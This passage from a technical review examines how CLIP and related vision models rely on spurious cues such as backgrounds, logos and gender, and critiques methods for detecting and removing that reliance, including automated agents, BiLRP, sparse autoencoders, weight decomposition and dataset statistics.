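Suppose a model favours teddy bears with children, but SAIA concludes that it favours classrooms. If the generator draws a child in nine of the ten classroom images and in none of the non-classroom images, the wrong explanation gets a predictiveness score of 95%. Using a different generator for the final evaluation helps only if that generator doesn't also tend to draw children in classrooms. The paper is unclear about whether Li and colleagues used a different one. According to the main text, the self-check uses an image generator called Flux, and the appendix lists DALL·E 3 as the one "used for the evaluation".

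GPT-4's comparison of the generated descriptions with the correct ones avoids this problem because it doesn't involve new images. SAIA still did better than the alternatives in that comparison, so it isn't only better at passing its own test.

Li and colleagues also tested SAIA with a faulty image generator. They replaced the prompt with an empty one in half of the requests, so the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and then changed its approach or ignored the images. But this error is easy to detect because the requested object, such as a teddy bear, is missing. A subtler error, such as an extra child in a classroom, would be less obvious.

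A subtler test used a tie detector built to favour men. Li and colleagues replaced "a person" in the prompts with "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the reliance at every setting but needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly men. Even without these replacements, the generator almost always produced a man when the prompt asked for a person wearing a tie. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one detector and an attribute that SAIA's instructions mention.

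### What the language model already expects

A language model may suggest that CLIP links scientists with laboratories because the language model's own training data link them. SAIA did worse on the benchmark's reversed models, such as the apron detector that favours men, though its scores still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's learned associations are a likely cause. The image generator could also contribute, because unusual combinations are harder to generate.

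An agent's right answers don't prove that it learned them from experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, a group that includes three of SAIA's authors, built an agent to explain the roles of components inside language models. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, but it matched published explanations about as well as a language model that just read one fixed set of results. Claude Opus 4.1, the language model behind both systems, could also describe one well-known set of components from memory.

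Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing scrambled results with the experimental ones. Performance fell sharply when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory alone couldn't explain the agent's success. Results also varied greatly between runs.

The same tests would be useful for SAIA. Researchers could have the language model predict each reliance before any experiment, or shuffle the scores among the images. If SAIA still reported that CLIP favours scientists in laboratories with the shuffled scores, that finding would have come from the language model's prior associations.

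### Searching real photographs instead

A search that uses only real photographs avoids the image generator's errors. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, presented an automated method of this type for image search. It doesn't design experiments as an agent does:

1. Collect images of one concept, such as people, and have a captioning model describe each one.
2. Have a language model extract objects and descriptions from the captions, and merge those with the same meaning.
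3. Have CLIP or a similar model rank the images by how well they match a text, such as "person".
4. Compare how often each description occurs in the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. Report large differences whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

Parent and colleagues searched FairFace for "person", then checked the resulting associations on UTKFace, another collection of faces. Of 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections. The table shows five of them as differences in percentage points between the top-ranked images and the whole collection. AIMv2 is another model that matches images to text.

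| Model | Description | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2 | Asian woman | +18.7 | +16.8 |
| SigLIP | Smiling woman | +7.7 | +15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Asian man | +6.9 | +1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Shirt | +6.1 | +0.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | Smiling | −8.7 | +2.0 |

The CLIP results look stronger than they are when judged only by whether the direction agreed. Of the six associations in CLIP models, one reversed and three shrank to less than 2 points. Some shrinkage was likely, because the researchers had selected differences of at least 5 points on FairFace.

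The captioning model makes mistakes too, but Parent and colleagues argue that these don't change the direction of an association. Suppose the captions mention an attribute in a share $a$ of the images that have it and a share $b$ of those that don't. If the attribute's true frequency differs by $\Delta$ between the top-ranked images and the whole collection, the expected difference in the captions is

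$$\Delta_{\text{captions}}=(a-b)\,\Delta$$

With $a=0.8$ and $b=0.1$, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7. The direction is right whenever $a$ is greater than $b$.

However, this assumes that the captioning model is equally accurate on both sets of images. Suppose 40% of the people in each set are smiling, but the captions include 60% of the smiles in the whole collection and 90% of those in the top-ranked images, where faces are larger. Smiling then appears in 24% of all captions and 36% of the top-ranked ones, a difference of 12 percentage points even though smiling is equally common in both sets.

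Even a real difference shows only a correlation. AIMv2 might rank smiling people higher because of the smile, or because smiling people more often face the camera. SAIA's edited images could in principle distinguish between these explanations, so the two methods complement each other.

### Adding a placebo

Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, looks for attributes that a vision model may be relying on. It compares images that the model gets wrong, or only just gets right, with training images that it gets right most confidently. A captioning model describes both groups, and a language model uses the differences to propose attributes. MD-PEEL then edits images to add or remove each attribute and measures the change in the vision model's score.

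Alavi found that these tests need a placebo edit, like the swap to different water in the earlier duck example. The images in the two groups have unusually low or high scores, so any large edit tends to change those scores, whether or not the attribute matters. SAIA may have a similar problem because it edits the highest-scoring photographs, and any large edit is likely to lower their scores.

MD-PEEL searches only for reliances on context, because one step removes candidates that are properties of the object. It would therefore miss reliances on the object's colour or pose. With access to the exact edits for each benchmark, it picked the right ones using only the model's errors. It worked less well when an image-editing model had to make the edits.

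### Other automated investigators

*DebugAgent* (2025) describes a system that generates its own attributes, finds combinations of them on which a model often fails, and then repairs the model. The tests included object detection. Like B2T, the system starts from errors, so it needs labelled images.

Newer language models may make better investigators than the one in SAIA, but they still do worse than experts on at least one related test. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on research with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features. The best agent, which used Kimi K3, scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for the expert reference. An agent using Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower than the best agent.

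People also have to decide whether a reliance is a problem, which SAIA doesn't attempt. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) recommends agents like MAIA for naming the features a classifier uses, but says a person should check the names. It adds that an accurately named feature can still be a shortcut. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates part of this judgement by flagging features that a model relies on but that rarely appear with the target across three datasets. That rule might not flag crosswalks, which often appear with pedestrians, even if the detector misses pedestrians where there is no crosswalk.

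No one seems to have independently replicated SAIA yet. Its results for CLIP and YOLOv8 would be a good place to start, because someone could repeat them with a known number of real photographs and edit only the classroom, laboratory or crosswalk.

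## How can a reliance be traced inside the model?

Researchers can trace a reliance in CLIP by finding the parts of the network that carry an attribute and switching them off. If the answers change, the model was using something that those parts carry. In one study, switching parts off raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%. Another study found much smaller gains. It is often unclear exactly what the researchers removed. Earlier sections covered the attention heads that carry written words and gender. With the methods below, researchers examine similarities between images, units smaller than heads, and the model's weights.

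### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap for a single prediction shows which part of the image the model used, but not which feature of that part. If the map for "duck" highlights the pond, the model may have used the water's colour, its ripples or the duck's reflection.

A heatmap also doesn't show whether the answer would change without the highlighted area. Suppose a classifier reports a salmon whenever its salmon score is above zero. In one photograph the score is 10, with 6 points from the angler's face and 4 from the fish. The heatmap attributes 60% of the score to the face, but without the face the score would still be 4 and the classifier would still report a salmon.

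Even the location a heatmap highlights can be misleading. Agarwal and colleagues compared CLIP's heatmaps with object masks that covered all foreground objects, including distractors such as a bucket. An error caused by a nearby bucket would therefore count as driven by the foreground.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of intact products. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's posture and expression; see *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*.) The detector's heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, with weaker contributions from the background, but location revealed only part of the problem. When the researchers also divided the contributions by fineness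 of detail, they found that those from the background came mostly from very fine, noise-like patterns.

Switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such patterns, raised the share of defects that the detector missed from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the images, in training and in use, largely solved the problem.

### BiLRP and the COVID-19 classifier

Kauffmann and colleagues wanted to find shortcuts in a model's embeddings before anyone used those embeddings for a particular task. They used BiLRP, which explains why a model gives two images similar embeddings.

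BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with one number that the network has computed and divides it among the inputs that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for every entry of both embeddings. If $r_{pk}$ is the part of entry $k$ that comes from patch $p$ of the first image, and $r'_{qk}$ the part that comes from patch $q$ of the second, the pair of patches contributes

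$$R_{pq}=\sum_k r_{pk}\,r'_{qk}$$

to the similarity, which here is the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, suppose an entry is 5 for one X-ray, with 4 from a printed label and 1 from the lungs, and 4 for another, with 3 from a label and 1 from the lungs. The entry adds 5 × 4 = 20 to the similarity. The two labels together account for 4 × 3 = 12 of this, and the two pairs of lungs for only 1. The remaining 7 comes from pairing a label with lungs.

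The researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. They trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. A US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection from before the pandemic supplied only negative images. A public collection on GitHub supplied 342 positive and 193 negative images from many places.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the negative ones as COVID-19.

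That 40% is 10 of 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 61%. The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. The test set had 70 positive images, all from GitHub, and 70 negative ones, of which 45 came from the NIH. A rule that called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have a balanced accuracy of 82%.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP gave pairs of positive X-rays similar embeddings largely because both had text-like annotations. In heatmaps for the classifier, annotations also often counted as evidence for COVID-19, while marks in the upper right corner, typical of the NIH images, counted as evidence against it. Negative GitHub images lacked these marks, which could explain the false alarms, but the two sources may also differ in contrast or equipment. Erasing the annotations and running the classifier again would show how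 many of the false alarms they caused.

Embeddings can also reflect properties that people can't easily see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that image compression and the camera model affect how similar two embeddings are. A map of patches or RaVL's regions could easily miss such a cue.

### Trucks with logos and fish with people

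Kauffmann and colleagues then tested general-purpose models, including OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50. For photographs of two garbage trucks, BiLRP linked the text logos in the lower left corners. For pairs of fish photographs, it linked the faces of the people holding the fish.

To see whether this affected accuracy, the researchers trained classifiers on each model's embeddings to distinguish 8 types of truck and 16 types of fish. They added a logo to every truck photograph, and they tested fish photographs with people separately from those without. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from images without captions or labels, while the supervised model learned from ImageNet's labels.

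| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | All fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck test is strong evidence because only the logo changed. CLIP made 78 errors on the 400 photographs with logos, 18 more than before the logos were added. About 43 of the 78 were predictions of "garbage truck", a class that made up less than 15% of the other models' errors.

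The fish test is harder to interpret. A model's accuracy on all the fish should lie between its accuracy with and without people, but for every model it is higher than both, probably because the researchers reweighted the types of fish when they tested photographs with people. Some of the drop in accuracy from the full set therefore has nothing to do with people. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without them. CLIP and the supervised model both did slightly better with people, even though CLIP's heatmaps highlighted faces and the supervised model's highlighted fish. Removing the person from each photograph would test more directly whether CLIP needs the face.

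The researchers also tried to remove the reliance on logos. Each filter in an early layer of CLIP produces a *feature map* showing where in the image it responds. The researchers removed the maps that responded most to text.

| Feature maps removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 85.0% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| Trucks, all with logo | 80.5% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 81.2% |

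Removing the first map eliminated most of the logo's effect, and removing five eliminated nearly all of it. With 20 maps removed, the logo had no effect, but accuracy on the ordinary photographs fell by almost 4 points, so some of those maps must have carried information about the trucks.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in CLIP often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can remove useful information too. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is an additional network that rewrites the model's activations, the numbers computed at one layer, as a combination of many features that are each rarely active:

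$$x=\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one patch or for the summary token, $n_j$ is the fixed direction of feature $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is how active that feature is. $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the features don't reproduce. Training favours a small $\varepsilon(x)$ and few active features. It doesn't use names for the features, so researchers usually work out what a feature means from the images that activate it most.

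Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32, turning 768 activations into 49,152 features. They then looked for features linked to a known spurious attribute. They split the training images by whether the attribute $A$ was present and selected every feature whose average activation was higher with it by more than a threshold $\tau$:

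$$F=\{\,j:\ \mathbb{E}[f_j\mid A]>\mathbb{E}[f_j\mid \text{not }A]+\tau\,\}$$

For example, with a threshold of 0.5, they would select a feature that averages 0.9 on water backgrounds and 0.2 on land. They then set the selected features to zero one layer at a time and measured worst-group accuracy.

They chose the threshold on validation images in two ways. In the strict version, they aimed to improve both overall and worst-group accuracy, while in the relaxed one they allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images for the best layer and autoencoder. In this version of CelebA, the task is to predict the person's gender, and blond hair is the spurious attribute.

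| Change to the model | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Selected features off, strict | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Selected features off, relaxed | 86.7% | 36.6% |
| Random features off, relaxed | 78.9% | 22.6% |
| Selected neurons off, relaxed | 80.6% | 22.4% |

The gains in the strict test are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a group of 180 photographs, so the rise from 77.8% to 81.1% means about six more were classified correctly. This was also the best result from nearly 60 combinations of layer and autoencoder, so a gain of that size is more likely to occur by chance. But random features, tested in the same layers and autoencoders, never raised the worst group's accuracy above 77.8% in the strict test. The gains in the relaxed test are more convincing, at about 16 photographs for CelebA and 14 percentage points for Waterbirds.

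The model still misclassified almost two thirds of the worst group on Waterbirds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other information, while local attributes such as hair are easier to separate in later layers. The best layers fit this idea, but two datasets provide little evidence.

The same approach worked better for written words. Switching off 495 features in the last layer raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on Disentangling, one of the sets of objects with misleading notes described earlier. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points.

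### From what a feature shows to what it does

A feature can have an obvious meaning and still hardly affect CLIP's answers. Joseph and colleagues tested this by making 12,000 features from one layer extremely active, one at a time. Only 1,322 strongly shifted CLIP's output towards particular words. One feature made CLIP answer "dragon" whatever the image showed.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, measured the effect of each feature on individual predictions. Switching off 30,000 features one by one for every image would be slow, so they estimated the result:

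$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

$a_j$ is the feature's activation, and the fraction is the rate at which the similarity $y$ between image and text changes with that activation. If the activation is 2 and the similarity rises by 0.01 per unit of activation, switching the feature off should lower the similarity by about 0.02. The estimate is less reliable when the relationship between activation and similarity is far from linear.

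They then searched for features that had a large effect but matched none of the expected concepts, which came from a long list of ImageNet class names. They also searched for features that mattered far more in one image than in a reference set. Neither search requires labels for a spurious attribute.

Researchers found hundreds of unexpected features across several CLIP models. Many came from words with several meanings, compound nouns, writing in the image or quirks of the dataset. The "water snake" errors on CounterAnimal may be an example of the compound noun problem.

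### Reading concepts from the weights

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Concepts* that sparse autoencoders trained on similar data can give different features. Their method, SITH, analyses CLIP's weights instead of its activations, so it doesn't require training an additional network.

Each attention head multiplies the information it moves by a matrix $W$, which determines what the head picks up and what it passes on. *Singular value decomposition* splits this matrix into simple parts:

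$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each part, the head reads information along the direction $u_i$ and writes it along $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Setting one $\sigma_i$ to zero removes that part and leaves the rest of the head intact. For example, if one part carries information about beaches and another carries information about the colour red, the beach information can be removed without affecting the colour information.

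Gentile and colleagues applied this to a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B:

1. Split the heads in the last four layers into 4,096 parts.
2. Describe each writing direction as a mixture of five phrases from ConceptNet, a collection of over a million concepts. The method picks phrases whose text embeddings add up to something close to the direction, and favours phrases that are related to each other. One direction matched "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island".
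3. Have GPT-5-mini, a language model, rate from 1 to 5 how strongly the phrases refer to a background or location.
4. Set the strength to zero for every part that scores 3 or more.

| Change to the model | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random parts removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background parts removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

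The choice of parts matters, because removing the same number at random made the model slightly worse. But removing whole heads, chosen with an earlier method, worked nearly as well, and splitting the heads added only 2.6 points in the worst group.

The gain is larger than in the autoencoder test, but the two studies used different models with very different starting points, so the numbers don't show which method is better. For comparison, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds with a method that involves further training.

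Gentile and colleagues call their method data-free. The decomposition itself uses no data, but they used an average image embedding from a large photo collection to match directions with phrases. They also asked GPT-5-mini about outdoor scenes and gave "forest" and "ocean" as examples, which suits the land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds. Their instructions gave a living room the lowest score, so someone worried about indoor backgrounds would have to rewrite them.

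### What does removing a component prove?

Removing a component gives stronger evidence of a reliance than a heatmap does, provided that the answers change and removing random components doesn't change them. But the component may also carry information that its label doesn't cover. For example, web photographs of beaches often include gulls, so a direction that matches "ocean beach" might also help CLIP recognise gulls. The gender heads had the same problem, since switching them off made CLIP worse at recognising nurses. Researchers could check for this by running the edited model on birds against a plain grey background. If its accuracy changed there too, the edit probably removed information about the birds.

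Worst-group accuracy can also rise while the reliance stays the same. Suppose a model recognises 25% of waterbirds on land and 70% of landbirds on water. An edit that makes "waterbird" a more likely answer for every image might change these figures to 45% and 50%. Worst-group accuracy would rise by 20 points, although the background would matter as much as before. Reporting accuracy for all four groups would help reveal this.

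Generating images from shifted embeddings can help identify what the shift changed. *HSFM* (2026) describes a method that uses hard examples to shift CLIP embeddings, then feeds the shifted embeddings to an image generator. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land became landbirds on water, and waterbirds on water became waterbirds on land. This suggests that the classifier trained on those embeddings had trouble with the unusual backgrounds. But the generator also adds details, so an image may show changes that the classifier wouldn't respond to.

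If an edit has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the edited feature, because other components may carry the same information. In the strict Waterbirds test by Joseph and colleagues, switching off features didn't improve accuracy on the worst group in 7 of the 12 layers. Yet the model almost certainly relied on the background, since it got only 22.4% of that group right.

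The choice of what to remove also limits what these methods can find. Joseph and colleagues needed labels for the spurious attribute. Gentile and colleagues used a language model instead of labels, but still had to tell it to look for backgrounds. The searches by Dreyer and colleagues can flag a feature without naming an attribute in advance, but a person still has to judge whether the feature is a shortcut, as with SAIA's findings.

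## Where do the shortcuts come from, and does scale remove them?

CLIP's shortcuts come largely from its training data. How often things appear together on the web predicts much of CLIP's gender bias and some of its errors on unusual combinations of objects. The training objective doesn't seem to stop CLIP from learning these associations. Larger models are more accurate, but they don't reliably depend less on shortcuts. Better-filtered data probably helps, though by much less than the reported 25 percentage points.

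### Gender in 200 million pictures of people

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so researchers study LAION-400M instead, which anyone can inspect and which other groups have used to train CLIP models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes how researchers labelled the people in it:

1. YOLO11 searched the 376 million images that were still available and drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199.9 million.
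2. Three chatbots that accept images labelled 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear.
3. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which the chatbots agreed and used most of them to train a SigLIP model to assign the same labels. (For some of the "mixed" boxes, two of the three chatbots were enough.)
4. The SigLIP model labelled all the boxes.

The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of the held-out test boxes, and it matched human labels 95% and 90% of the time in two other datasets. Two people checked 648 images and found no case where it confused men and women, though it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

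Men made up 42% of the boxes and women 35%. Men were also overrepresented by 57% in images whose captions contained a crime-related word. This fits the 2021 audit, in which CLIP put more men than women in crime-related classes. The results for race fit less well, because Black people were overrepresented in these images by 51% and White people underrepresented by 22%, but CLIP chose crime-related classes most often for White faces in the audit. The audit used a model trained on different data, and its results depended heavily on the list of classes.

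The researchers then compared the dataset with models trained on it or on similar data. They took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it and calculated the share of women among the images that showed only women or only men. They measured CLIP's bias for a word $c$ as

$$d(c)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in M}\cos(x,c)}{\operatorname{SD}_{x\in F\cup M}\cos(x,c)}$$

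where $F$ and $M$ are sets of images of women and men. If "sailor" has an average similarity of 0.20 with the women and 0.22 with the men, and the standard deviation is 0.02, the bias is −1.

A straight line fitted to the two measures had an R² of 0.71 when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other image sets. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the researchers measured the share of women among 100 generated pictures per word, and the R² values were 0.64 and 0.63. They say in summary that the data predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias in both kinds of model.

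### What the 60% to 70% means

R² is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for, not the share of the bias that the data caused. Suppose an image generator doubled every imbalance, so that a word with 40% women in the data had 30% in the generated pictures, and a word with 60% had 70%. All the points would lie on a straight line and R² would be 1, even though the generator had added half of the imbalance in the pictures.

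The remaining 30% to 40% could have several causes. A word can become associated with a gender indirectly, through other words that often appear near it. The relationship may be curved, but allowing for a curve raised R² by only one to three points. Some of the remainder must be measurement error. With 100 generated pictures per word, for example, a share of women near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The training process may also amplify some associations more than others. The study can't determine how much each cause contributes.

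The match between the imbalance in the data and the bias in CLIP could also be overstated, because the gender labels come from SigLIP, which is itself a CLIP-type model. If SigLIP treats a nurse's uniform as a sign that a half-hidden person is a woman, the measured imbalance will partly reflect the same association as CLIP's bias. The human check suggests that this is rare. The best test would be to retrain CLIP on data with a different gender balance, which the researchers leave to future work. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions linked the words to people who weren't White.

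### Things that rarely appear together

The same approach works for objects. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) counted how often 21,718 words appeared together in LAION-400M's captions. They scored the pairs with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the numerator of the NPMI formula in ContextShift. Like NPMI, PMI accounts for how common each word is, so it separates unusual pairs from pairs that are infrequent only because their words are rare.

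Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet class together with something else, and tested whether a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M could name the class. Its accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a correlation that high must come from comparing averages over groups of pictures. It shows that the trend is very regular, but the 14-point gap is a better measure of its size.

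An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would also lower accuracy. Qu and Xie therefore ran a second test on real ImageNet photographs. They pasted a picture of another object, at most 10% of the size of the photograph, in a random place. Accuracy was 10 points lower for the most unusual pairs than for the most common ones. This is better evidence because the original object stayed the same and the pasted picture was equally likely to cover it in both cases. Accuracy may be lower for unusual pairs because the pasted object raises the scores of the classes it usually appears with.

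Captions leave out much of what is in a picture. A caption may mention a duck but not the pond, so CLIP can learn to associate the word "duck" with ponds even when counting words in the captions wouldn't reveal the link. An existing CLIP model's associations also influenced which image-caption pairs went into LAION-400M, because the dataset includes only pairs to which that model gave a similarity of at least 0.3.

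### Does contrastive training offer any protection?

CLIP learns from captions instead of fixed labels, which might in principle make it less prone to shortcuts. Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't, using a simplified mathematical model. Each image-caption pair has a label $y$, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a background $a$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$. Two numbers describe the pair:

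$$z_{\text{bird}}\sim N(y,\ \sigma_1^2),\qquad z_{\text{bg}}\sim N(\mu a,\ \sigma_2^2)$$

The image and the caption are both linear functions of these numbers, plus noise. The proof assumes that $p$ is close to 1, that the background is less noisy than the bird, and that $\mu$ is at least $1+\sigma_1^2/2$, which makes the background the stronger signal. It also assumes linear encoders and a simpler loss, which rewards higher similarity for real pairs than for false ones.

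The main step is that training sets the weight between an image feature and a caption feature according to how strongly they vary together in the data. Backgrounds vary together with the names of birds, so they get a weight too. The model answers "waterbird" when the following score is positive:

$$S=(1+\sigma_1^2)\,z_{\text{bird}}+\mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{bg}}$$

(The paper has $2\mu p-1$ as the second weight, which is correct only if $\mu=1$. The conclusion still holds with the corrected weight.)

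With $\mu=2$, $\sigma_1=1$ and $p=0.95$, the weights are 2 and 1.8. A typical waterbird scores 2 × 1 + 1.8 × 2 = 5.6 on water and 2 × 1 − 1.8 × 2 = −1.6 on land, where the model classifies it as a landbird. With $\sigma_2=0.5$, the model would correctly classify more than 99% of birds on their usual background and misclassify roughly 77% of the others.

The theorem shows that this kind of training fails when the background is a strong and reliable cue. It doesn't cover ordinary classification, so we can't conclude from it that ordinary classification would do equally badly.

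To make that comparison, Wang and colleagues put objects from nine COCO classes on coloured backgrounds and linked each class to one colour in 80% of the training images. They trained OpenAI's CLIP models further on these images, either with CLIP's own loss or as ordinary classifiers. In the test images with changed colours, each class appeared on colours linked to the other classes.

| Network | Further training | Usual colours | Changed colours |
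|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP loss, caption names the object | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP loss, caption names object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary classification | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP loss, caption names the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP loss, caption names object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
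| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary classification | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing would score 11%, so most of these models were choosing the wrong class based on colour. Training with CLIP's loss did not consistently prevent this. It did better than ordinary classification in one case, the ViT-B/16 with object captions, but worse with the ResNet-50.

The networks in the rows without further training lost less than 2 points of accuracy when the colour was changed, even though OpenAI had trained them with the same loss. They began to depend on the colour only after further training on images in which colour predicted the class.

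Wang and colleagues also tested coloured digits with perfect captions, in case CLIP's text encoder had been the problem. The two kinds of training again gave similar results. This was to be expected, because with perfect captions CLIP's loss becomes ordinary classification of the digit and the colour.

### Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published the largest study of this question. They measured how the properties of 194 public CLIP-type models relate to accuracy on ImageNet and to worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

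| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Model size barely predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead a model. ImageNet accuracy isn't a good predictor either, with a correlation of 0.27. A SigLIP model and a CLIP model both scored about 83% on ImageNet, but the SigLIP model's worst-group accuracy was 86.4% and the CLIP model's was 31.2%.

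Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training data too. Sarridis and colleagues therefore made 26 comparisons within 11 sets of models, where the models in each set differed only in size. The larger model was on average 2.63 points better on ImageNet, 0.56 points worse on CelebA's worst group and 4.22 points worse on UrbanCars' worst group.

The average drop on UrbanCars is too uncertain to show that larger models do worse. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and equally well in one, with differences ranging from −48.0 to +35.2 points. The standard error of the average difference would be about 4.8 points even if the comparisons were independent, which they aren't, because a set of three models supplies three overlapping comparisons.

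The losses are also concentrated in SigLIP and SigLIP2 models. In all five sets of these models, the largest did worse than the smallest, by 19.5 points on average. In the other six sets, the largest model scored 6 to 8 points higher than the smallest in four, was level with it in one and scored 45.6 points lower in the last.

A model's reliance on context probably doesn't change by 48 points from one size to the next. As with the edited models in the previous section, some of the change may come from a model giving one answer more often, for example by labelling more cars "pickups" whatever the background.

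### Why larger models did better on CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues were more optimistic about model size. On CounterAnimal, which tests models on animals against easy and hard backgrounds, larger CLIP models generally had smaller drops in accuracy. More training data alone made little difference.

Both studies tested CLIP models of four sizes trained on LAION-2B, a set of 2 billion image-text pairs. The table lists the models from smallest to largest.

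| Network | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | Drop | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 78.4% |

The largest model did best on both tests, and the results conflict mainly for ViT-H/14. Part of the disagreement comes from testing different models, since CounterAnimal's results don't include any SigLIP models, which had the most consistent losses on UrbanCars.

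The number of misleading cues probably matters too. On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues found that the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the second object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the second object was, and 0.16 when both were. CounterAnimal varies only the background, and larger models still tended to do better on UrbanCars when only the background was misleading. Qu and Xie's results also fit this pattern. The accuracy gap between common and unusual pairs of objects was only slightly smaller for the largest of four CLIP models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

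CounterAnimal also differs from UrbanCars in using real photographs rather than composites. Larger models may be better at recognising an animal in an odd pose or in its summer coat, and so do better on CounterAnimal's hard photographs without depending any less on the background. But larger models don't always do better on real photographs. In the matched comparisons, they did slightly worse on the worst group of CelebA photographs.

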